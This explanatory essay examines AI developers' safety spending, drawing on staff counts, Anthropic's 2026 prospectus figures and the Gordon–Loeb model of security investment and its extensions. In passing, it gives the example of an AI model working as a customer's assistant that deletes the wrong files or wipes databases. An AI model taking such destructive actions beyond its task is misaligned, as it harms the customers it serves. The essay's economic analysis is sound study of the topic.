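# How much should AI developers spend on safety under economic pressure?

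## What counts as safety spending, and how much do AI developers spend?

Safety spending is the staff time, computing power, outside services and potential revenue that an AI developer uses or gives up to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe. The most relevant developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They train these models by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months, then sell access to them. The same staff and chips could be used to build the next model, serve customers or check a model for dangerous behaviour, so time spent on one task is unavailable for the others.

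An AI model working as a customer's assistant may delete the wrong files, and a criminal may use one to write malware. At the extreme, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning included in about 94 pages of risk factors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic presumably spends something on preventing such harms, but the amount is hard to determine, partly because people disagree about what counts as safety spending.

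### The forms it takes

Salaries are the visible part of safety spending. Safety researchers study how to make a model do what its developer intends, how to read what goes on inside it, and how to tell whether it has learned something dangerous. They also need computing power, often a lot of it, and an experiment on a large model uses chips that the company could use for training or for paying customers.

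Before release, developers test a model by having staff and hired outsiders try to get it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a practice called red-teaming. After release, they monitor its use. Automatic filters screen requests and replies, at a small computing cost per conversation, and investigators look into suspicious accounts. Developers also pay to protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters. Security spending, which covers protecting models, data and systems against theft, intrusion and sabotage, is one part of the safety budget.

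Delaying a release for safety work can cost a developer revenue, and its accounts don't record that loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose the company held back a new model for a month of extra testing and lost 5% of that month's sales. The testing would have cost about $280 million on top of the testers' wages.

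The same applies to turning business away. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan recounts that the company had refused to make its models available for all lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

A developer can also spend on safety by refusing revenue from customers who break its rules. According to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Cutting all of them off would be safety spending on a large scale, but it would also have commercial benefits. Some outside experts think much of this use is distillation, in which someone queries a model a vast number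 of times to train another one, and stopping that protects Anthropic's business.

A developer could reasonably count the cost of training from human feedback as either safety or product spending. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Raters tend to prefer answers that decline to explain how to build a weapon, as well as answers that are clear and do what the user asked, so the same training run makes the model both safer and more useful. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, and it became a standard step in turning a text predictor into a chatbot that companies can sell.

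### Whose loss counts

Judging whether a budget is big enough requires a few terms from economics, which one invented example can illustrate. In this example, a developer faces a 2% chance this year that thieves copy its best model, which would cost it $500 million in lost sales.

The expected loss is the probability of the harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause, here 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. The $500 million is a private loss because it falls on the company itself. If the thieves also use the model to break into hospitals and banks, those victims might lose another $1.5 billion. The social loss, which is the total for everyone including the company, would then be $2 billion. The hospitals and banks had no say in how well the developer guarded its model, so if nobody compensates them, their $1.5 billion loss is an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people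 who have no part in it.

Underinvestment means spending less than the amount at which one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of social loss. Suppose another $1 million of security would lower the chance of theft from 2% to 1.9%, reducing the developer's expected loss by $500,000 and society's by $2 million. A developer that declines to buy it has underinvested, even though the security would cost the developer more than it could expect to save.

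With AI, the two kinds of loss could differ greatly. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might do more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

### Counting people

The most widely repeated figure for current safety spending is a headcount. Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the staffing figures behind the remark "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

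The figure looks more exact than it is. Mentat notes that Olson does not disclose a counting method and that the column does not define "safety role", even though alignment research, red-teaming, policy work and policing user abuse are different jobs. Reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200. If both numbers belong to the same count, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That seems low for two companies with large safety research programmes, and it suggests either a narrow definition or figures from more than one source.

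The 3.4% figure depends heavily on who counts as safety staff and which workers they are compared with. Including enough red-teamers, abuse investigators and security engineers to double the count would raise the share to 6.8%. Comparing the original 373 only with technical researchers would raise it to about 10%, if those researchers make up a third of the workforce. Neither adjustment is based on an actual count.

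A developer's safety share can also fall because the rest of the company grows. The research group Epoch AI analysed job advertisements at the leading developers and found that sales and related work had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Advertisements don't show how many people were hired, but the trend matters when tracking the safety share over time. A company with 100 safety researchers among 3,000 employees has a safety share of 3.3%. If it hires 1,000 salespeople, the share drops to 2.5% without any safety project closing.

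Safety's share of staff also differs from its share of spending, because a headcount leaves out computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of the company's audited accounts. If each of OpenAI's 200 or so safety staff costs $2 million a year in pay and shares (a guess, and perhaps a generous one), the team costs $400 million, or 1.2% of that total. If each also uses $5 million of computing power a year, the share passes 4%.

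Headcount also leaves out a newer kind of safety work, the research that models do. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". That work appears in the accounts as computing, so a developer could double its safety research or let it shrink without any change in headcount.

### Counting papers and dollars

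Published research is another measure, since anyone can count it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis posted online, classifies each developer's publications as safety research or not, then fits a trend line to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI did better than its reputation would suggest, and its safety share was rising. The analysis has major caveats. The companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do, and their publications were collected in different ways. Google DeepMind's list came from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's came from posts on their websites, where OpenAI seems to set a higher bar than Anthropic.

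Publication counts probably overstate the safety share of developers' research, because developers have good commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, which brings them credit. A count of papers also doesn't reflect cost, since an essay counts the same as an experiment that used thousands of chips for a month.

The evidence on dollar spending is even weaker. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned wiki page, puts worldwide safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion on making AI more capable, and warns that the figures depend heavily on how safety spending is defined. The page gives the ratio as roughly 100 to 1 or 150 to 1, but if capability spending is exactly $100 billion, the ratio is between about 80 to 1 and 143 to 1. Another model on the same wiki starts from about $500 million a year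 for safety research, so the site's estimates differ by a factor of up to 2.5. All of these figures are worldwide totals, and none shows how much of the spending comes from AI developers.

The definition of safety spending could change the total more than any refinement of the estimate. If Anthropic had dropped every customer who broke its rules in the first nine months of 2026, and if forgone revenue counts in full, the lost revenue alone would have exceeded the wiki's annual worldwide figure. Counting it in full would overstate the loss, though, because Anthropic could have sold some of the freed computing power to other customers.

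For computing power, people usually cite OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety research 20% of what it had secured by then, which was a promise about future use, not a measurement of actual use.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it first sells them shares. The filing, which Anthropic later amended several times, gave outsiders a much better view of a developer's finances. In November the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

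EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $16.286 billion. Given an operating loss of $693 million, computing made up a little over half of all operating costs. The computing total includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them and answering customers, so nobody can work out from it what share went to safety.

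Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. The wiki's highest estimate of annual safety spending worldwide is less than 1% of that remaining cash.

Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers far more than it has in cash. Early accounts of the total differed because they included different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for leases, Fried cited $637 billion of computing commitments, and Mowshowitz came to roughly $800 billion. Rijo reported that Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion in the amendment of November 2, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

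Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, and about $213.8 billion belongs to deals with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to AdValorem's investor note *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can pay it out of cash, but it can cover later years only by growing, and its growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

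The same quarter shows where safety teams are likely to come under pressure. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. When a company is renting extra chips at a premium, it could rent fewer of them by using the chips that run safety experiments to serve customers instead. Safety research therefore becomes more expensive when customer demand rises, even for a company with $131 billion in the bank.

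Anthropic may soon have to do more of that research. Rijo found a new statement in the November amendment that Anthropic expects it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own progress, and crossing it triggers extra safety requirements.

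The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from three weeks later, uses the same wording for this duty. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, while the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters.

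The duty to balance usefully permits directors to accept a lower profit for the sake of safety, but it doesn't set how much weight they must give safety or how much they must spend on it. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter as the case that such a charter is meant to avoid. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, whatever they thought of the buyer. Experts told Ortutay that the arrangements leave Anthropic wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come only when that benefit gets expensive.

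Pledged gifts from Anthropic and its founders should not count as safety spending either. The company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, about $70 billion at the listing price, and its founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. A developer could keep all such promises without testing its models any more carefully.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. A prospectus is weak evidence, in either direction, of how much a company would sacrifice for safety. The company wants to attract shareholders, who may be put off by forgone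 profit, but it also wants to avoid lawsuits, which gives it a reason to list every sacrifice it might conceivably make.

### Does product work belong in the count?

Developers can fairly object that all these estimates miss most of their safety work. The engineers who stop models from inventing facts or wiping customers' databases work on product teams, as do many of the people who run training from human feedback. Abuse filters are part of the service, and a company would guard its model weights even if it cared only about its trade secrets. Buyers seem to value this work. Fortune (2025) attributed part of Anthropic's success with large companies to its focus on safety, which gave corporate technology buyers some assurance that its models were less risky than competitors'.

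The objection could change the numbers a good deal. The 3.4% figure counts only the safety teams among 11,000 employees. If the other employees spend a tenth of their time on work that makes the models less harmful, the safety share rises to 13%. Nobody has shown that a tenth is the right figure, but it does not sound absurd, and a critic who insists on 3.4% has to explain why that work should be excluded.

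Product work counts as safety spending as far as it reduces harm, but developers already have strong commercial reasons to do it. A customer who loses a database complains and cancels, which costs the company revenue. Customers don't complain when a model gives a stranger useful advice on growing a pathogen, or pay extra for the month of tests that would have caught the problem. Including product work therefore raises the safety total without showing how much goes to unprofitable safety work. Spending on specialist safety teams needs the same scrutiny, since some of their work also helps sell the product.

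Even an exact total wouldn't show whether a developer spends too little on safety, because that depends on what the next dollar would buy. A developer that spends 3% may already have taken every precaution worth its price, while one that spends 13% may still have skipped some cheap ones.

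## How much should a company spend to protect itself from loss?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend on computer security to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The Gordon–Loeb model counts only the company's own losses, not harm to outsiders. It became popular outside universities. Gordon told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of his business school, that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended it as a guide for small businesses.

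The model's best-known result is that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection. That limit depends on conditions that AI safety work may not meet. It is more widely useful to apply the reasoning behind the limit, which is to compare the next dollar spent on protection with the loss it prevents.

### How the model works

Gordon and Loeb define the threat probability, t, as the chance that someone attacks a company, and the vulnerability, v, as the chance that an attack succeeds against the company's present defences. In their model, a successful attack costs the company a fixed sum. They assume that the company can change its vulnerability but not the threat, so they multiply t by this sum and call the result L. The expected loss before any new spending is then v × L.

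The company can spend an amount z on extra protection. The breach probability function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- S(z, 0) = 0. An asset that no attack can breach stays safe, whatever the company spends.
- S(0, v) = v. With no extra spending, the vulnerability stays where it is.
- Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the company likes, though never all the way.

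The company's gain from spending z is the fall in its expected loss, minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Because each dollar achieves less than the one before, the company should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. In calculus, that point is where

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

Here ∂S/∂z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing extra.

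Gordon and Loeb also assume a risk-neutral company, which judges investments only by their average return. In their example, one investment has even odds of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000, and another has even odds of gaining $40,000 or $60,000. Both gain $50,000 on average, so a risk-neutral company has no preference between them.

### A worked example

Suppose thieves are certain to try to copy an AI developer's best model this year, and they have a 20% chance of succeeding (v = 0.2). A theft would cost the developer $500 million. Since the attempt is certain, L is the full $500 million, and the expected loss is 20% of that, or $100 million.

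To find the best budget, the developer needs to know how quickly money lowers the risk. The first of Gordon and Loeb's two functions is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. α is positive and β is at least 1. Putting this function into the stopping rule gives

αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1

and solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

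If αβvL is 1 or less, the first dollar doesn't pay for itself and the best spending is zero.

Let β = 1 and α = 0.05 per $1 million, so the first $20 million of extra security would halve the chance of theft. Then αβvL is 5, and the best amount to spend is (√5 − 1) / 0.05, or about $24.7 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 8.9%.

| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus expected loss |
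|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 13.3% | $66.7 million | $76.7 million |
| $24.7 million | 8.9% | $44.7 million | $69.4 million |
| $50 million | 5.7% | $28.6 million | $78.6 million |
| $100 million | 3.3% | $16.7 million | $116.7 million |

The first $1 million saves the company about $4.8 million of expected loss. The 25th saves $1.01 million and the 26th only $0.97 million, so the company should stop at about $25 million. At that point it still has about one chance in eleven of losing its model, but reducing the risk further would cost the company more than it would save.

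The developer in the earlier example of underinvestment faced a 2% chance of the same theft. Its αβvL is only 0.5, so it should spend nothing extra for its own protection.

### Where the 37% comes from

In the worked example, the developer spends 24.7% of its expected loss. When β is 1, the best share can never exceed 25%, which it reaches when αvL is 4. For other values of β, the highest possible share is

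[β / (β + 1)]^(β+1)

This comes to 30% when β is 2 and 35% when β is 10. As β grows without limit, it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, where e is a mathematical constant equal to about 2.718.

Gordon and Loeb's second function is

S(z, v) = v^(αz+1)

Since v is a probability below 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. The best spending is then

z = ln(x) / [α × ln(1/v)], where x = αvL × ln(1/v)

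provided that x is above 1. As a share of expected loss, this works out at ln(x)/x, which is never more than 1/e. Two rather different functions therefore have the same upper limit.

The limit is a share of expected loss, so it isn't comparable with the 3.4% of staff who work on safety at the leading developers. But a company can use it to work out how large its expected loss must be to justify a given budget. OpenAI's safety team costs a guessed $400 million a year. If the 37% limit applies and the company spends that money only to protect itself, the budget makes sense only if its expected loss without the team is at least $1.1 billion a year.

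### Why the most vulnerable assets may deserve less

With the second function, a company should spend most on assets of medium vulnerability. The same spending that cuts a 20% vulnerability to 4% cuts a 95% vulnerability only to about 90%. For one set of values (α = 0.00001 per dollar and L = $400,000), Gordon and Loeb calculate that spending pays only when vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. They give the example of a company that wants to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret, where so many people could leak the news that even mild secrecy may be too expensive.

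A training technique that hundreds of an AI developer's engineers know may be hard to protect, because rivals could hire those engineers. The developer might do better to spend the money on protecting its model weights, which fewer people need to access.

In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Jan Willemson, a researcher at the Estonian company Cybernetica, doubts that the second function describes any real threat in its plain form. Under that function, an asset with a vulnerability of 100% would stay at 100% however much the company spent. Tanaka and Matsuura had found some support for the function in Japanese data on email viruses, but they only showed that it fitted better than Gordon and Loeb's other function, and Willemson calls the evidence "rather remote". He also found that the original assumptions allow the more vulnerable of two assets to end up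 safer after the same spending, and he proposed a fourth assumption to rule that out.

Spending can also fall as vulnerability rises if the worst weaknesses are easier to fix. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, applies the model to an imaginary maker of household appliances. The company estimates each database's value and chance of a breach, puts the two in a grid, and adds protection $1 million at a time as long as each million reduces the expected loss by at least $1 million. A database worth $100 million gets $4 million of protection if its vulnerability is 20%, but only $3 million if its vulnerability is 80%, because the guide assumes that the worst weaknesses are the easiest to fix and the company runs out of worthwhile fixes sooner.

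*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that spending never falls as vulnerability rises if an extra dollar lowers the breach probability at least as much for a more vulnerable asset as for a less vulnerable one. Gordon and Loeb's first function meets this condition, but their second does not. A company therefore needs to know how well protection works on its most vulnerable assets before deciding whether to prioritize them.

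### When the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit holds for every function that meets their three assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He used the function

S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k

where b is the price of complete security and the breach probability stays at zero once the company has paid it. Return to the developer with a $100 million expected loss, and let b be $100 million and k be 2. The expected loss after spending z million is then 100 × (1 − z/100)², and the next dollar stops paying for itself at $50 million. The developer should spend half of its expected loss, twice as much as in the worked example, although it started with exactly the same risk.

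Strictly, Gordon and Loeb's assumptions require k to be above 2, so Willemson's function can approach 50% but not reach it. The assumptions also rule out complete security, so he replaces the part of the curve beyond the best level of spending with one that falls towards zero without reaching it.

Willemson then dropped the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which he saw no economic reason to keep. This allows k to be any number above 1. At k = 1.1, the best level of spending can reach 79% of expected loss, and that maximum approaches 100% as k approaches 1. When k is close to 1, each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before until hardly any risk is left, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too.

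Kjell Hausken had already broken the limit by changing more of the model. One of his functions is S-shaped, so that early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot, and the returns then tail off:

S(z, v) = v / [1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)]

If γ is 0.05 and φ is 0.1 per $1 million, and the developer has the same 20% vulnerability and $500 million loss, the first dollar it spends saves only 50 cents. A manager who applied the stopping rule from the first dollar would therefore spend nothing. Yet the best budget is about $51 million, which reduces spending plus expected loss from $100 million to $62 million. If the vulnerability were 10%, the best budget would be zero, because no amount of spending would pay for itself. With a curve like this, a small change in the estimated risk can move the best budget from zero to tens of millions of dollars.

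Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge proved that the 37% limit holds when the breach probability is log-convex in spending, meaning that the percentage of the remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never rises. Both of Gordon and Loeb's functions have this property, but in Willemson's the percentage grows with each dollar.

Lelarge's proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, z. At that point the next dollar saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original expected loss must have been at least

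R × e^(z/R)

Dividing z by this amount shows that spending is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R) of the original expected loss. Since u × e^(−u) is never larger than 1/e for any positive u, spending is at most 1/e of that loss.

Lelarge also explains why log-convexity might be a sensible assumption. Suppose a company can buy protections that work independently, such as a filter that stops half of attacks and a second check that stops a third of whatever gets through. Each one multiplies the remaining risk by a fixed factor. A sensible company buys the best value first, so each later dollar removes a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. This argument is reasonable for separate layers of defence, but it fails when one protection is useless without another.

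### What carries over to AI developers

Much AI safety work seems to be all-or-nothing. Suppose a thief can reach a developer's model through either of two computer systems, and securing each one costs $20 million. Securing only one achieves nothing, because the thief would use the other. Securing both lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 2% and cuts the expected loss by $90 million. A manager who approved one project at a time would turn down the first and never reach the second. The developer should spend the $40 million, which is 40% of the original $100 million expected loss, and securing both systems would still be worthwhile at $89 million.

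Research can also have a threshold. A method for detecting deception in a model may be nearly useless until it is reliable enough for the developer to act on its results. Gordon and Loeb recognized that companies often have to buy security in large pieces, but they defended their smooth curves by arguing that a company can usually spend in small increments, for example by adding staff time. That argument works for monitoring and customer investigations but is less convincing for research, where ten extra people may produce nothing for two years.

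Set-up costs cause a related problem, because the proof for Gordon and Loeb's two functions assumes that the company already has some security and pays no new fixed costs. In the worked example, the developer's net gain from security spending is $30.6 million, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount in set-up costs. If it must first pay $20 million for a secure facility, its total budget rises to $44.7 million, or 45% of expected loss. If the facility costs $31 million, it should spend nothing.

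The developer also has to estimate the probabilities, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for doing so. A bank can look at past attacks on other banks, but an AI developer has much less evidence for estimating how likely its next model is to help someone make a biological weapon. In the worked example, the developer would spend nothing extra if the vulnerability were 2% and $69 million if it were 80%, so knowing only that the vulnerability is between those figures does little to help it set a budget.

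Uncertainty about how well safety work succeeds makes the budget just as hard to set. If money bought a fifth as much protection as in the worked example (α = 0.01), the developer should spend nothing. If it bought four times as much (α = 0.2), the best budget would be $17.4 million, less than the original $24.7 million because the developer would need less money to remove most of the risk. A safety breakthrough could therefore justify either a larger or a smaller budget, depending on how effective the earlier methods were.

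*Investing in Cybersecurity* says the main limits of the approach are imprecise values and imprecise probabilities, but argues that systematic estimates are still better than an ad hoc decision. That seems right for choosing between two projects with similar uncertainties. The argument is weaker for setting the total budget, because the guess about the probability can alone determine the answer.

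A developer that considers one harm at a time could spend too little, even with good estimates. Suppose it faces three harms, each with an expected loss of $15 million, and research reduces each risk as security does in the worked example. Considered alone, none of the harms justifies any spending, because αvL is only 0.75. But if the same research lowers all three risks together, the combined expected loss is $45 million and the best budget is $10 million. Gordon and Loeb did not model one investment that protects several assets with related risks. Alignment research, which tries to make a model do what its developer intends, might well be such an investment.

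### Losses too large for averages

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from the start, writing that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They reasoned that risk neutrality becomes unrealistic when the loss is immense, because a decision maker would rather pay the average cost for certain than risk a disaster.

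In the worked example, spending $50 million instead of $24.7 million lowers the chance of theft from 8.9% to 5.7%, but it raises the developer's spending plus expected loss by about $9 million, so a risk-neutral company would refuse. A company with $100 billion in the bank could survive losing $500 million to a theft, but a start-up that would be bankrupted by the same loss might reasonably pay the extra $9 million. Homeowners do the same when they pay more for insurance than they get back in claims on average.

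Gordon and Loeb expected the best level of spending to rise with risk aversion, but they did not calculate by how much. The 37% limit therefore does not apply to a cautious company facing ruin, even if protection has the diminishing returns that the proofs require. Anthropic has warned investors about catastrophic or existential risks, and the model leaves out losses of that kind.

A developer can still use the stopping rule for ordinary losses, such as outages, stolen customer data or an AI model that deletes files. It can also use the rule to compare two ways of reducing the same catastrophic risk, since the size of the loss affects both equally. But it cannot use the economic model to decide how much to spend in total on preventing a catastrophe.

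### When risk grows with capability

Gordon and Loeb use a single-period model in which the threat and the potential loss are fixed. A company that adopts more capable AI may change both. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, April 2026) studies a company that decides at the same time how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. The paper concerns businesses that deploy AI, not the developers that train it.

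Let D stand for how widely the company deploys AI, c for the system's capability, and m for the severity of a breach. Choi assumes that security spending z leaves a breach probability of D / (D + z) and that a breach costs m × c × D. Wider use gives attackers more ways in, and it also increases the damage. The best security spending is zero while c × m is 1 or less. Above that threshold, it is

z = D × (√(cm) − 1)

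If c × m is 4, the company should spend one unit on security for every unit of deployment, and the breach probability is a half. If c × m is 9, it should spend two units, and the probability falls to a third. But the remaining expected loss rises from two units to three for each unit of deployment, because the cost of a breach grows faster than its probability falls.

The zero-spending result applies only to security against the additional risk that AI brings, since Choi assumes that the company keeps its ordinary security. For a fixed level of deployment, the rule is the one given by Gordon and Loeb's first function with v = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/D. The threshold is also the same. The company should spend nothing if the first dollar would save less than a dollar, and the best security spending never exceeds 25% of the loss that AI would otherwise cause.

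Choi adds a new way for the company to respond to danger, which is to use less AI. When severity, m, is above 1, the company at first deploys less AI as capability improves. For example, Choi gives health care a severity of 2 because the average breach there costs $9.77 million, about twice the average across all industries. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00, and it recovers only as capability rises further. The company gives up some of the benefit of AI as well as paying for security, so its security budget understates the full cost of avoiding harm.

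These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not estimates of what hospitals do. Choi's results also depend on companies giving more capable systems wider access to data and tools before putting controls in place to contain those systems. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations said they gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. As Choi acknowledges, the survey doesn't show that access grows with capability. If a company gives each system only the access its task requires, a more capable model won't necessarily cause a worse breach.

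Developers have less room to break that link for theft. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, however carefully the developer's customers limit the model's access. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains a better model, and the loss from a theft doubles to $1 billion. The best amount for it to spend rises by 75%, to $43.2 million, and the chance of theft falls to 6.3%. The remaining expected loss still grows from $44.7 million to $63.2 million. A developer that kept the same security budget from one model to the next would fall further short of the best amount, even considering only its own interest.

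The thieves may also improve. Gordon and Loeb held the threat constant and did not model attackers who adapt to better defences. If attackers use AI to find weaknesses faster, the developer's vulnerability can rise even though its security team does everything it did the year before.

### A spending ceiling for AI agents

Despite these problems, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the 37% result directly to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as placing orders or sending messages. In their book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, released as a preprint in October 2026, they advise organisations to add up the expected harm from an agent's actions and spend no more than a third of that amount on controls such as human review, automatic cut-offs and records of what the agent did. They describe an organisation that spends more as "over-insuring".

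Some of their advice is sound. They warn against elaborate review of low-stakes actions, where an hour of a reviewer's time prevents little harm. They also point out that an organisation cannot estimate the expected harm without good records of its agents' actions.

The 37% ceiling is harder to defend. Record-keeping systems and automatic cut-offs have large set-up costs, which Gordon and Loeb's proof does not account for. Darapaneni and colleagues say the result holds under broad assumptions, but they do not show that agent controls have the diminishing returns it requires. They also acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters of their own model of human review.

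That model gives a reason to doubt the ceiling. It assumes that harm from unreviewed actions grows faster than their number, because errors spread between actions. In the book's medium-stakes example, the basic harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $1 and the agent takes 1,000 actions. Without any reviews, the expected harm is $2,000. The cheapest policy is to review about 917 actions, which costs $917 and leaves about $75 of expected harm.

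The best review budget in this example is therefore 46% of the expected harm, well above the recommended third. Each review prevents a little less harm than the one before, but this decline is too slow for the 37% limit to apply. An organisation that spent only the recommended third would stop after 667 reviews, saving $250 on reviewers but accepting $325 more in expected harm.

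## How much should be spent when most of the harm falls on others?

The budgets calculated so far are based only on the company's own losses, so they are too small when an incident also harms outsiders. If those outside losses can be priced, economists can add them to the Gordon–Loeb model. For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, economists have started from the value people place on their own lives, and the resulting budgets are percentages of national income.

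### Adding outsiders' losses

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, extended the model to externalities. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* restates the extension, the social loss replaces L in the stopping rule, with Lᴾ for the company's own loss and Lᴱ for outsiders' losses:

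−(∂S/∂z) × (Lᴾ + Lᴱ) = 1

The 37% limit then applies to the expected social loss, under the same conditions as before, so each dollar of expected harm to outsiders raises the most that should be spent by about 37 cents. This limits a company's shortfall, but the shortfall's actual size depends on how well protection works.

Suppose the theft in the worked example would cost outsiders $4.5 billion on top of the $500 million it would cost the developer. The total loss is then ten times as large, so αvL rises from 5 to 50, and the best amount to spend becomes (√50 − 1) / 0.05, or about $121 million.

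| | No extra spending | Best for the company | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spending | $0 | $24.7 million | $121.4 million |
| Chance of theft | 20% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Company's remaining expected loss | $100 million | $44.7 million | $14.1 million |
| Outsiders' remaining expected loss | $900 million | $402.5 million | $127.3 million |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $1,000 million | $471.9 million | $262.8 million |

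Raising the security budget from the level that is best for the company to the level that is best for society costs about $97 million and prevents $306 million of expected loss, but the company gets only $31 million of that saving. At the higher budget, the company's spending and remaining expected loss total $135.5 million, and it would be better off buying no extra security.

When the loss is ten times larger, the best budget is only about five times larger, because each dollar saves less than the one before. With this function, the saving from the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square of αz + 1, so a tenfold increase in the loss raises the best value of αz + 1 by the square root of ten, from 2.24 to 7.07. That means αz rises from 1.24 to 6.07, and spending rises by a factor of 4.9. A further tenfold increase in the loss would raise the best budget by a factor of only 3.5,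 to $427 million.

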